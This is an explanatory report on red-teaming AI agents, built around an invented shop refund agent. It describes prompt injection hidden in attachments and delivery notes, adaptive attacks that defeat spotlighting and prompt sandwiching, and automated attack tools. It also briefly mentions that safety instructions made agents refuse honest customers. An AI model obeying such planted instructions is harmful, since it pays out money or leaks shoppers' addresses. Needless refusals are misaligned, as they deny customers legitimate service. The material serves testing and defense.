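Manual red-teaming is slow and expensive, and can be inconsistent, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026). The three, who work for the IT services company Infosys, favor combining automation with human oversight. Two other 2026 papers describe systems that automate much of the work, but neither compares its system with human testers on the same target.

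The first is AI-Infra-Guard, a free tool from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Yang, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) that each layer of an agent system needs its own kind of evidence. A scanner can recognize an outdated server by its version number, but finding a flaw in a tool's code may take reasoning. Testers can observe an agent's behavior only by conversing with it, and they can measure a model's resistance to attack only over many trials.

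AI-Infra-Guard tests a deployed agent's behavior by conversing with it. It first works out what the agent can do, then runs four attackers in parallel, which look for data leaks, misuse of tools, obedience to hidden instructions and access to other people's data. Each attacker starts with mild requests and escalates only after a refusal. It barely probes for abilities the agent lacks, and it stops looking for a type of flaw once it has confirmed one case. The tool reports how many messages the test took.

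These rules save money, but stopping at the first success can show only that a flaw exists. The shop would also want to know how often the attack works and whether other wordings work. The tool pastes its hidden instructions into the conversation as if they came from a document, so it wouldn't test how the refund agent handles a real attachment.

Yang and colleagues report no measured results for these conversations, but they do for another part of the tool, which scans add-on packages for agents. Depending on the model behind it, the scanner caught 94.9% to 99.7% of the risky packages and wrongly flagged 1.2% to 18.7% of the safe ones. Tencent sells cloud services and has an interest in the tool's adoption, and the scanner uses Tencent Cloud's threat data.

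The second system comes from Dreadnode, an American security company. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that takes a goal in ordinary English, chooses from more than 45 attack methods, runs them and writes up the results. All three authors work for Dreadnode, and testers need access to its platform to use the system.

They tried it on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, with 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. It ran 674 attacks, with 7,727 attempts in total, in about three hours without anyone writing code. Attacks that gave the model a false role or setting worked better than those that encoded the request, which again resembles social engineering.

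The headline success rate was 85%, but the outcomes in the paper are less impressive:

| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial compliance | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

The 85% figure matches the 573 "findings" divided by the 674 attacks. Only 421 attacks got even partial compliance, so the other 152 findings appear to be attacks that the system counted as refusals. The paper also gives success rates of 96% to 100% for the three attack types. These can't average to 85%, so those rates must be based on a different count. A client would need to see the outcomes of the attacks as well as the 85% figure.

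The subtitle, *From Weeks to Hours*, describes a speedup that the paper doesn't measure. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the system's choices with an expert's, and they say a full assessment takes days. They tested the system on a model that only wrote text, so the trial doesn't show how well its attacks on agents' tools work.

Automated tools commonly test only an agent's text. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) assesses PyRIT, a free Microsoft tool, against the CSA guide. PyRIT handles long adversarial conversations well and keeps good logs, but on its own it can't observe which tools an agent uses. If the refund agent said it was refusing a refund but paid it anyway, PyRIT would record a refusal. The CSA estimates that PyRIT covers about 80% of what testers need to examine an agent's replies, but 40% of what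 they need to check the behavior of the whole system. It also found that experts still have to choose the goals, interpret the results and find a model that will write attacks.

For the refund agent, the firm should automate repetitive work, such as trying hundreds of versions of a false story or rerunning old attacks after a change. People should choose the goals and invent the stories, at least for now, since they wrote far better ones than models did in the tests by He and colleagues. Someone also has to connect the automated attacker to the payment log, or it will score the agent on its replies instead of the refunds it issues.

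### Confirming a finding

One $180 refund shows that the attack can work, but it may have been a fluke. The firm restores the test copy to its starting state, runs the same attack 20 times, and gets a refund in seven runs. It then sends the forged damage report another 20 times without the hidden instruction and gets one refund. The second set of runs tests whether the agent would pay anyone with a convincing damage report. If it would, defending against hidden instructions would not stop the refunds.

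Srivastava and colleagues warn that a success rate can change from one session to the next, and suggest repeating the whole exercise to get a rough benchmark. The number of runs needed is a statistical question that also affects comparisons between vendors. At a minimum, the firm should report "7 of 20" instead of "35%", so readers can see how little data there is.

A person then checks each success against the payment log. Dheekonda and colleagues note that automated judges can report false successes or overstate severity, and their platform lets a reviewer correct a judgment and record the reason. For each finding, the firm records the starting state, the attack, the results of every run, including failures, and the name of whoever confirmed it. The vendor can then reproduce the attack without contacting the tester.

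During the live week, a human tester tries the attack twice on orders the firm placed itself, and nobody at the shop notices. The second attempt sends $180 to the firm's own card, which shows that the flaw exists in the live system as well as the test copy.

### Rating severity

By the end of the engagement, the firm has three findings. It rates each one by the damage, whether anyone can undo it, what access the attacker needs, and how reliably the attack repeats.

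| | Hidden instruction in an attachment | Another shopper's address | False rule on the policy page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Up to $200 per order | A stranger learns where someone lives | Refunds of up to $200 for anyone who asks |
| Can anyone undo it? | Rarely, once the thief has the money | No | The shop can correct the page but may not recover the money |
| Access the attacker needs | An email account and an order | An email account | An employee's password |
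| Successful runs | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Rating | High | High | Medium |

The address leak is the least reliable attack, but it rates higher than the false rule, which works every time. Anyone can keep emailing the agent until it reveals a shopper's address, and the shopper can't undo the leak. A thief can add the false rule to the policy page only after stealing an employee's password, and may then have easier ways to get money.

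The damage also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If the vendor later lets the agent change delivery addresses, the same hidden instruction could redirect parcels, and the firm would have to rate the finding again.

CVSS, the usual scale for rating flaws in ordinary software, covers the attacker's access and the effect on data and systems. It was designed for software that behaves much the same way each time, so it accounts only coarsely for how reliably an attack works. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) project adapts this kind of scoring to AI agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance used the project's list of core agent risks to choose its PyRIT tests. A shared score would help a vendor compare findings from several firms, but the shop would still need the separate ratings, because an attack that works in 2 of 20 tries and can't be undone calls for a different response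 from one that works every time but needs a password.

Dreadnode's platform rates findings automatically, based on the type of goal and how fully the target complied. Any misuse of a tool with a compliance score of at least 0.9 out of 1 counts as critical. By that rule, stealing $5 and stealing $5,000 would get the same rating. A reviewer can change the rating, but must know the shop's business to see why it needs changing. The firm should therefore agree on the ratings with the shop, and record the reasons for them and any disagreement.

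### Fixing and retesting

The vendor first tries the easiest fix for the hidden instruction, adding a sentence telling the agent to ignore commands in attachments. The firm reruns the original attack 20 times on the changed copy, and the attack fails every time. If the retest ended there, the firm would report the flaw as fixed.

A tester gets half a day to adapt the attack. She moves the hidden instruction from the attachment to the delivery note, an input the firm had found during mapping, and gets a refund in four of 20 runs. The new sentence blocked one route to the agent but didn't fix the underlying weakness.

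The vendor then changes the refund tool so that it rejects refunds on orders past their return date unless an employee approves. The firm repeats both attacks and gives the tester another half-day. It also sends 100 ordinary refund requests, because a fix can make an agent refuse honest customers, as extra safety instructions did in tests by He and colleagues. The refund agent handles 98 of the 100 correctly, the same as before the change.

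The firm's record of the retest includes the new version number, the exact change, who approved it, and the results before and after. It also names the person at the shop who accepted any remaining risk. In the retest, the agent still tried to pay in five of 20 runs of the delivery-note attack, and the tool rejected all five attempts. The report should give both numbers, because the agent still sometimes obeys the hidden instruction and could act on it through another tool that lacks this check.

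## What can a report claim about coverage?

The firm found three flaws in the refund agent, and the shop will ask how many it missed. Testers can't answer that, but they can say what they examined and how hard they tried. Either kind of statement is a coverage claim.

AI red-teamers sometimes use "coverage" more broadly. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, the proposal for public red-teaming, describes it as a comprehensive view of a system's entire "harm surface". No report can honestly claim coverage in this sense, because nobody could list every email a stranger might send to the refund agent, let alone try them all. A report can only claim how much of a countable set the testers tried.

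### Threats, routes and effort

A firm can claim that it covered a list of threats, such as the twelve categories in the CSA's guide. It can also claim that it covered the system, meaning the inputs an attacker can write to and the actions the agent can take, which for the refund agent are the 42 combinations on the map. Or it can describe how much effort and access the attacker it imitated had, in days of skilled work, messages sent and access to the agent's inner workings.

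A test can be complete by one of these measures and poor by the others. Suppose another firm tests the refund agent for a single afternoon, using a published list of ten risks. The tester marks two as not applicable, because the agent has no tool for running code and no other agents to talk to. She checks a third only by reading the vendor's list of software components. For each of the other seven she sends one email, and the agent refuses all seven. She can truthfully report that she addressed all ten risks. But she sent only seven messages, and they covered at most six of the 42 combinations because she never tried an attachment, a delivery note or a tracking page.

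A lot of effort can also cover few threats. In the earlier invented example, a firm spent six weeks extracting $3,400 from the live shop, but because it was looking for money, it would have had little to report about most other threats.

Coverage of the system is harder to fake than coverage of a list, but it depends on how complete the map is. If the firm had overlooked the delivery note in the order records, it could have tested every combination on its map and still missed a working attack. A map of single combinations also leaves out attacks that use several in a row, such as saving a false note in the agent's memory to make a forged document convincing days later.

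Effort is the easiest of the three to count but the hardest to interpret, because twenty days of work by someone who has never run a confidence trick are less useful than the same time from someone who has.

### What the shared threat lists offer

The list of ten in the example is a real one, OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, OWASP published it on December 9, 2025, and each of the ten risks has a documented real-world incident behind it. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a page that links the list to a set of AI governance controls, gives several of the official names, including agent goal hijack, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and human-agent trust exploitation. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes goal hijacking as caused by malicious content. For the refund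 agent, that content could be text in an email or an attachment.

A list based on incidents directs testers to failures that have already happened. It tends to miss attacks that nobody has tried yet or that have gone undetected. It is also a list of security risks, so it leaves out unfair treatment of shoppers.

NIST's draft taxonomy from November 2026 classifies attacks more than it prioritizes them. It groups them by the type of machine learning, the stage in the system's life when they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A report that used these headings would have to replace "tested for prompt injection" with something closer to "tested against a thief who can email the agent but can't read its instructions". The draft also has a new index of attacks on agentic systems, so reports can cite exact entries.

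The draft builds on the March 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). That edition describes its taxonomy and definitions as "not intended to be exhaustive", according to a passage a reader quoted on Schneier on Security (2025). A firm that works through every entry therefore shouldn't imply in its report that it has covered every threat.

Neither list specifies how hard a tester must try before marking a category as tested. In the retest of the refund agent, a tester using a checklist could have marked goal hijacking as tested and passed once the attachment attack stopped working. Half a day later, a tester got refunds by moving the same instruction to the delivery note. Both attacks count as goal hijacking, so the checklist would not have shown whether anyone had tried the second one.

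A category can also hide large differences in what its attacks do. In its agent-hijacking tests of January 2025, CAISI looked at five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by task, and the average gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom. CAISI also found that AgentDojo, the benchmark it used, didn't address three risks it considered priorities, so even a perfect score would have left them untested. These were running an attacker's program, stealing data in bulk and sending personalized phishing emails. CAISI wrote tasks for all three, and the agent frequently carried them out.

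### How other security tests report their gaps

Clients were asking about untested areas well before AI agents existed. *Security Testing by Methodology* (Wepfer and Herzog, 2009) lists questions that executives have after a security test, including whether the testers left anything unexamined and how much security has improved since the last test. The paper is about the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual (OSSTMM), a free guide first released in 2000.

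Version 3 of OSSTMM, from 2010, includes a form on which testers state which tests they completed, completed only in part or didn't do. An earlier version also required them to give a reason for each gap and sign the form. Under that version, testers who skipped modules because time ran out or the client refused couldn't call the result a full OSSTMM test of that area.

The manual has fierce critics, as the title of *The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual* (2020) suggests, and only members of the institute that publishes it can read its draft fourth version. The form is still a good idea. For the refund agent, it would add a "partly tested" label to the firm's map for combinations that got only one quick try.

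The penetration test guidance from FedRAMP (2022), the US government program that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, went further and made six attack vectors, or routes of attack, mandatory for every service. These vectors apply fairly well to agents.

| FedRAMP's mandatory route | Nearest equivalent for the refund agent (invented) |
|---|---|
| Outsider to the provider's company | Send phishing emails to the vendor's administrators |
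| Outsider to the service | Email the agent as a stranger |
| Customer to the provider's management system | Start from the shop's account and try to reach the vendor's controls |
| One customer to another | Use one shop's agent to reach another shop's orders |
| Mobile app to the service | Not applicable, because the product has no app |
| Software installed at the customer to the service | Attack the add-on that the vendor installs in the shop's order system |

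The test plan had to address every route on the list or explain why one didn't apply, and the report had to justify omissions again. A government official had to approve any deviation. Testers could record a provider's refusal to allow a route as a high-risk finding, so a provider couldn't improve its report by keeping testers away from a weak spot.

FedRAMP also specified some of the test conditions. The provider had to give testers two full customer accounts so they could check whether one customer could reach another's data. The refund agent's vendor could do the same with two invented shops, which would let the firm test a route that its scope sheet currently forbids. But the guidance set no minimum number of days or attempts, so testers could fill in all six rows after either a brief test or a thorough one.

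That approach is being phased out. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) treats penetration testing as one of many ways for a provider to look for weaknesses continuously. The new rules become mandatory on December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027. *FedRAMP Penetration Testing*, a guide from Elevate, a consultancy that sells this kind of advice, says that providers now define the scope of their own tests, based on what handles federal data and what an attacker could realistically reach. Elevate warns that leaving out the likeliest targets produces "a clean report that means nothing". The old and new certification paths will overlap, since existing certificates stay active until at least the end of 2028, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*.

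Continuous testing suits products that change as often as agents do. Under the new rules, providers should automatically check samples of anything new or significantly changed. At least every seven days, those offering the highest class of service should also check parts that are likely to drift from their intended settings. But buyers lose a fixed list to compare each report with. If every provider sets its own boundary, each report has to explain where the boundary is and why.

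Under the 2022 guidance, providers let the testers' phishing emails through their spam filters and testers bypassed web firewalls, so that the test would reach whatever was behind them. The 2026 rules instead advise providers not to weaken security to make testing easier. Either choice can be sensible, but an attack that succeeds with the filters off may fail with them on, so the report should state which defenses were running.

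### What zero successes can show

Suppose the firm has a large pool of false stories. It draws 300 at random, sends each to a freshly restored test copy, and asks for a refund above $200 without approval. If the agent never pays, the firm can work out how high the stories' success rate might plausibly be, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero.

If each message has a probability *p* of succeeding, then the probability that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

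(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore about 1% per attempt. If the true rate were higher, the firm would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of the bound.

| Attempts, all of which failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
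| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to the retest in which the attachment attack failed 20 times out of 20. That result is compatible with an attack that still works about one time in seven. Even a 1% success rate isn't reassuring, because email is free and a thief can keep trying.

The calculation requires the attempts to be independent, and red-teaming often breaks this condition without anyone noticing. If the firm had sent ten stories 30 times each, it would still have 300 failures, but it would have learned about only ten stories. If each story either always works or never does, the repeats add nothing, and the bound on the share of stories that work is 26%. Failing to restore the copy between attempts causes a different problem, since an earlier attempt may stay in the agent's memory and make it more likely to reject later stories.

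The bound also applies only to attacks drawn from the same source by the same method. Suppose the pool holds 10,000 stories and 20 of them work every time. A randomly drawn story then succeeds 0.2% of the time, and 300 random draws have about a 55% chance of missing all 20. The firm's bound of 1% would be correct for random draws. But a thief reads the agent's replies, drops what fails, and develops what seems promising. He needs to find only one of the 20 stories to succeed every time he uses it.

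The firm's tester got the $180 refund by forging the courier's report that the agent had mentioned in a refusal. A formula that treats the attempts as repeated draws from one pool can't account for a tester using what an earlier refusal revealed, and sending more messages from the pool wouldn't help much either.

The bound is still useful when the people emailing the agent don't adapt to it. Honest shoppers don't revise their emails to defeat the agent, so if the firm sends 300 typical requests and the agent never overpays, about 1% is a reasonable upper limit on how often it would overpay similar customers. The bound also applies to criminals who send stock tricks copied from the internet, provided the firm draws its test emails from the same stock.

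### What adaptive attackers achieved

Random draws and adaptive attacks can produce very different success rates. In CAISI's January 2025 tests, AgentDojo's strongest ready-made attack succeeded 11% of the time, while an attack written for the model being tested succeeded 81% of the time. Running the ready-made attack thousands more times would have made the 11% estimate very precise without revealing the higher rate.

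*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to each defense. The developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses. With the adapted attacks, the rate was above 90% for most of them.

Nasr and colleagues run their automated attacks in a loop. A program proposes attacks, scores how close each came to working, and uses the better ones to write the next batch. In one version, a language model suggests changes to the most successful messages. In another, the attacking model learns from its scores. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defenses by hand.

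Two of the defenses rely on the wording of the agent's prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the agent should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defenses, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People in the competition found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. One attack from the search presented the attacker's goals as steps in a "one-time credential validation" that the user's task supposedly required first. It got past prompt sandwiching because that defense only reminds the agent of the user's task, and the attack looked like part of that task.

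These results don't show how much work a thief would need to do. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken at all. A thief with $500 might succeed much less often. They also caution that the figures for different defenses aren't necessarily comparable. Most of the defenses they broke are meant to keep a model from being fooled, unlike a hard limit in the payment software.

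About a year after its first tests, CAISI helped analyze a much larger public competition run by Gray Swan, a security company. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models weren't consistently safer.

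Attackers fooled every model at least once, with an average of more than 19,000 attempts per model, so asking whether an attacker can fool the model inside an agent has become less informative. If a firm reports that nobody could hijack an agent built on a leading model, its testers most likely stopped too early. The useful findings are how many attempts and how much skill a successful attack took, and whether any money moved afterward.

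In the competition, attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but attacks that had beaten only weak models seldom worked on the more robust ones. If a firm tested a strong agent with a library of old attacks collected from weak models, the agent would therefore look safer than it is. Some families of attack worked across many models and situations, and these are the obvious ones to try first.

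In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI (NIST, 2026). NIST presents the proof as support for securing AI systems through continuous monitoring and updates. That fits the experimental evidence and is another reason to put a date on a coverage claim.

### Do outside participants widen coverage?

A firm's testers tend to think of the attacks people like them would think of. One proposed remedy is to invite the public to test as well. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues that company teams miss harms because they're too alike, know too much about the system, or rely on the developer's categories of harm. It also argues that standard lists of harms are too general for most engagements, because norms differ from place to place.

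The paper describes three exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organized with public bodies in late 2024. The first, part of a NIST pilot, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three language models misbehave in assigned settings, for example by getting a meal planner to give harmful advice or a film and TV guide to reveal spoilers. The organizers chose testers for the second, an in-person exercise on office software, from the 30 highest scorers in the first. These testers looked for six kinds of harm from a NIST list and judged whether the list was useful for red-teaming. The third exercise, with Singapore's IMDA, looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages.

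This plausibly widened coverage, since a team that works only in English would struggle to find bias in eight other languages. But the paper doesn't measure the gain, because it doesn't compare the public's findings with those of a company team given the same systems and the same amount of time. Picking the second group by score may also have favored people who were good at one kind of attack over people who would notice something unusual. Several authors work for Humane Intelligence, which has an interest in more such exercises.

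The refund agent's vendor could easily set up a fair test of whether outsiders add coverage. It could give identical copies of the agent to its usual firm and to a group of ordinary shoppers, allow both the same number of hours, and count the distinct flaws that only one of them found. The shoppers would probably be worse at hiding instructions in attachments, though they might be better at noticing that a polite but ungrammatical complaint gets a smaller refund. Until someone runs that comparison, a report can state that outsiders took part and who they were, but it can't claim their participation as extra coverage.

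### A coverage statement for the refund agent

The firm can write a statement that separates the three claims and gives a reason for each gap. The following example is invented and uses the engagement from the previous section.

| Item | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Product | A test copy of version 3.1, with the shop's settings of June 1; the live agent in the final week only |
| Attackers considered | A thief with $500, a month and any number of email accounts; a dishonest shopper with a genuine order |
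| Attackers left out | Corrupt employees at the shop or the vendor |
| Threat list | Of OWASP's ten entries, the firm attacked seven, checked one on paper and found two not applicable |
| Inputs and actions | Of 42 combinations, 26 tested, six partly tested, four untested and six out of scope |
| Meaning of "tested" | At least 100 automated messages, plus an hour in which a person revised the attack after each refusal |
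| Partly tested | All six combinations that start from the agent's memory, because other goals took priority |
| Untested | Four of the six that start from courier tracking pages, because the imitation pages were ready only in the last two days |
| Out of scope | All six that start from the approver's replies, because the shop ruled out an accomplice on its staff |
| Defenses running | The email filter was on; the test copy lacked the payment processor's fraud checks |
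| Testers' knowledge | Only the agent's replies for the first week, then its instructions as well |
| Not examined | Whether the agent treats some groups of shoppers worse than others |
| Valid until | The vendor changes the model, instructions, tools or permissions, or six months pass |

The threat-list row would look the same in the report on the single afternoon. The other rows show the difference, as does a second table on the effort behind each goal in the main test, before the vendor made any fixes.

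| Goal | Tester-days | Automated messages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund on an order that doesn't qualify | 8 | 14,000 | Achieved; a hidden instruction in an attachment worked in 7 of 20 runs |
| Refund above $200 without approval | 5 | 7,000 | Not achieved |
| Another shopper's address | 5 | 8,000 | Achieved in 2 of 20 runs |
| False note in memory that affects a later customer | 2 | 1,000 | Not achieved |

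The firm should describe the two failures differently in the summary. For the memory goal, it should write that it made a brief attempt and that the shop shouldn't rely on the result. For the refund above $200, it can write that its testers spent five days adapting their attacks and didn't get one. It can add that 300 of the 7,000 messages were drawn at random from its pool of stories, and that probably no more than about 1% of messages from that pool would work. It shouldn't calculate a bound from all 7,000, because the automated attacker revised most of them in response to the agent's replies. It also shouldn't write that the agent is secure against large unauthorized refunds, even if the vendor wants to publish that claim.

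## When can results from different vendors or testers be compared?

Suppose the shop is thinking of replacing its refund agent with a rival vendor's. The current vendor advertises an attack success rate of 4%, and the rival's report gives 30%. These figures can't be compared directly because the testers counted differently. The current vendor's testers reported the share of single attempts that worked. The rival's testers made ten attempts at each goal and counted the goal as achieved if any of them worked. An attack that works 4% of the time has about a 34% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts, so the rival's agent may be slightly safer.

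In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft Research set out two conditions for comparing such rates. Both rates must describe the same thing (conceptual coherence), and each must measure it accurately (measurement validity). They draw a parallel with drug trials, where a higher two-year survival rate on a new drug than three-year survival rate on an old one wouldn't show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part.

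The true attack success rate, α, is the probability that a certain kind of attacker would achieve a randomly drawn goal under stated conditions, such as the number of attempts, as scored by a judge that makes no mistakes. The goal is drawn from all those the attacker might pursue, weighted by how likely each one is. A published rate only estimates α, because testers have a sample of goals and an imperfect judge. Two published rates can be compared if both are good estimates of the same α.

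None of this matters if the firm only wants to prove that a stranger can steal $180. One confirmed theft is enough for that.

### Attempts per goal

If an attack has probability *p* of succeeding each time, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

For an attack that works 1% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
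|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

Chouldechova and colleagues critiqued a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an old open model from Meta. In that comparison, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established one called GCG. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. For each harmful request, the team tried 49 combinations of settings, took eight responses from each, and had a scoring model choose the most promising of the 392 responses. GCG adds a string of characters to the request. The team refined that string over 500 steps and then took one response.

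So 0.89 is roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while 0.31 is the share for which the only response generated was harmful. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but these two numbers aren't enough to establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test in which GCG also gets 392 attempts, using the intermediate strings it produced.

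They then reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 100 harmful requests and 49 responses to each request under each combination of settings. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings made the answers more random. Randomness made many requests less likely to succeed and gave others a small chance where they'd had almost none. The average therefore stayed about the same, but 49 attempts were enough for the small chances to produce successes.

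Suppose 20 goals out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is 20% whether each goal gets one attempt or 49. If each attempt at any goal instead has a one-in-five chance of success, the rate is again 20% with one attempt but nearly 100% with 49. The formula therefore works for a single goal, but it gives only an upper limit when applied to an average over many goals. The shop's comparison of 4% with 30% assumed that all goals were equally hard, and the shop would need the results for each goal to check that.

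Real results show this spread. With safeguards off, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. If every goal had been equally hard, the second figure would have been almost 100%.

Repeated attempts can make an attack technique look more effective than it is. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 attempts per request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 of the same requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, 50 times each, on a very random setting. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the earlier comparison, the best jailbreak scored 88% on that model and most of the others scored less than 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but repeating the plain request seems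 to have worked about as well as most of the jailbreaks. A firm that reports a success rate for its forged courier's reports should also report how often the refund agent pays when someone repeats the request without them.

Even a single set of results can produce two very different success rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report released with the model in September, describes a coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of the attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%). Anthropic reports both figures, but a competitor's advertisement could accurately quote only the 78%, and Anthropic's could accurately quote only the 9%.

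### Which goals count

Testers' choice of goals can also raise or lower the success rate. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that violate the usage policies of large AI companies, and the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of them on the first try, without any jailbreak. In some categories, the compliance rate was above 80%.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps and another about how adult websites charge their subscribers. They judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be fine. High rates in such a category mostly show that the models answered ordinary questions.

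The same thing could happen with refund agents. If the rival's testers counted an attack as successful whenever the agent revealed the length of the return period, which is on the shop's website, the success rate would be high even though the attacks did no harm. The shop should ask for the list of goals and cross out the ones it doesn't care about before it looks at any success rate. It may also want to weight the remaining goals by the damage they would do.

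### When the judge is wrong

Suppose both firms use the same goals and the same number of attempts. Each still needs a judge, meaning the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Judges make two kinds of mistake, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how these affect the published rate:

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that the judge counts as successes.

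In one example, attackers succeed against two systems exactly half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's results correctly. The error rates below follow from those figures and the two measured rates.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes the judge catches (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Failures the judge counts as successes (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
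| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks considerably more vulnerable, but only because the judge's mistakes differ between the two systems. This can happen even when a vendor advertises "an 80% accurate judge" or a buyer insists that both vendors use the same judge.

If a person checks enough of the judge's decisions to estimate both error rates, the firm can correct the result by rearranging the formula:

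α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (46 − 16) / (76 − 16), or 50%, for system A and (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), also 50%, for system B. The person has to check a separate sample from each system. Chouldechova and colleagues complain that jailbreaking studies rarely do this.

They also cite cases in which judges treated systems differently. Two judges often mistook the distinctive safe responses of Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, for compliance, but seldom made this mistake with other models. Attacks that add nonsense characters may cause a model to give rambling answers, and judges tend to count some of those as successful attacks. Other researchers found that models used as judges favor their own output.

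False positives distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare, as they now are in some tests of leading models. Suppose attackers truly succeed in 0.1% of attempts, and the judge identifies every real success but also flags 1% of the failures. The measured rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Repeated attempts make this worse. If the judge's mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of recording at least one success in 100 attempts at a goal that nobody achieved. The formula is the same as for repeated attacks, with the judge's false positive rate in place of the attacker's success rate.

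The firm can avoid most of these mistakes for stolen refunds and leaked addresses by relying on the payment log and the planted canary. But logs can't show whether a settlement was unfair or a promise misleading, so a report that covers several kinds of goals should state who or what judged each kind.

### Rating the difficulty of an attack

Companies that send their own staff fake phishing emails ran into a similar problem when they took a falling click rate as progress. NIST warns that the rate can also be low because the email was too easy to spot, irrelevant to its recipients, or similar to an earlier exercise.

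The Phish Scale, set out in a user guide by NIST (2023), takes the email's difficulty into account. Trainers count the cues, which are visible signs that the email is fake, such as a misspelled name or a strange sender. They also rate how well the email's story fits the recipient's work, using five elements scored on a five-point scale. Infosec Institute's *The Phish Scale* shows how the two combine:

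| | Story fits closely | Story fits moderately | Story fits poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some cues | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many cues | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

GoDaddy's fake holiday bonus would probably have landed near the top left. Attacks on agents also vary in how obvious their cues are and how closely they fit the target's work. An email that openly orders the refund agent to ignore its instructions has an obvious cue, while a forged courier's report that the agent itself asked for fits the agent's work closely. But the cues can't be rated the same way for agents, because models differ so much in what alerts them. In the tests by He and colleagues, adding explicit commands helped the attacker against GPT-5.4 but not against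 Claude Opus 4.6, so a trainer who rated those attacks by reading them would have been wrong about one of the two models.

Testers could rate attacks by their results instead. They would run each attack many times on a fixed panel of reference agents and record how many agents it works on, much as exam boards try out questions before using them. CAISI found that attacks that work on robust models tend to work on weaker ones, but seldom the other way round, which suggests that attacks can be roughly ranked. The rating would also have to include what the attacker knew about the agent, whether they wrote the attack for that agent, and how many attempts they had. It would need an expiry date too, since developers train their models on known attacks.

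Anthropic's published results show how much test results depend on the attacker. Anthropic tested its models on the same 40 coding scenarios with two versions of Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained the newer version for longer and on a wider variety of attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. "Probes" are an added defense that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

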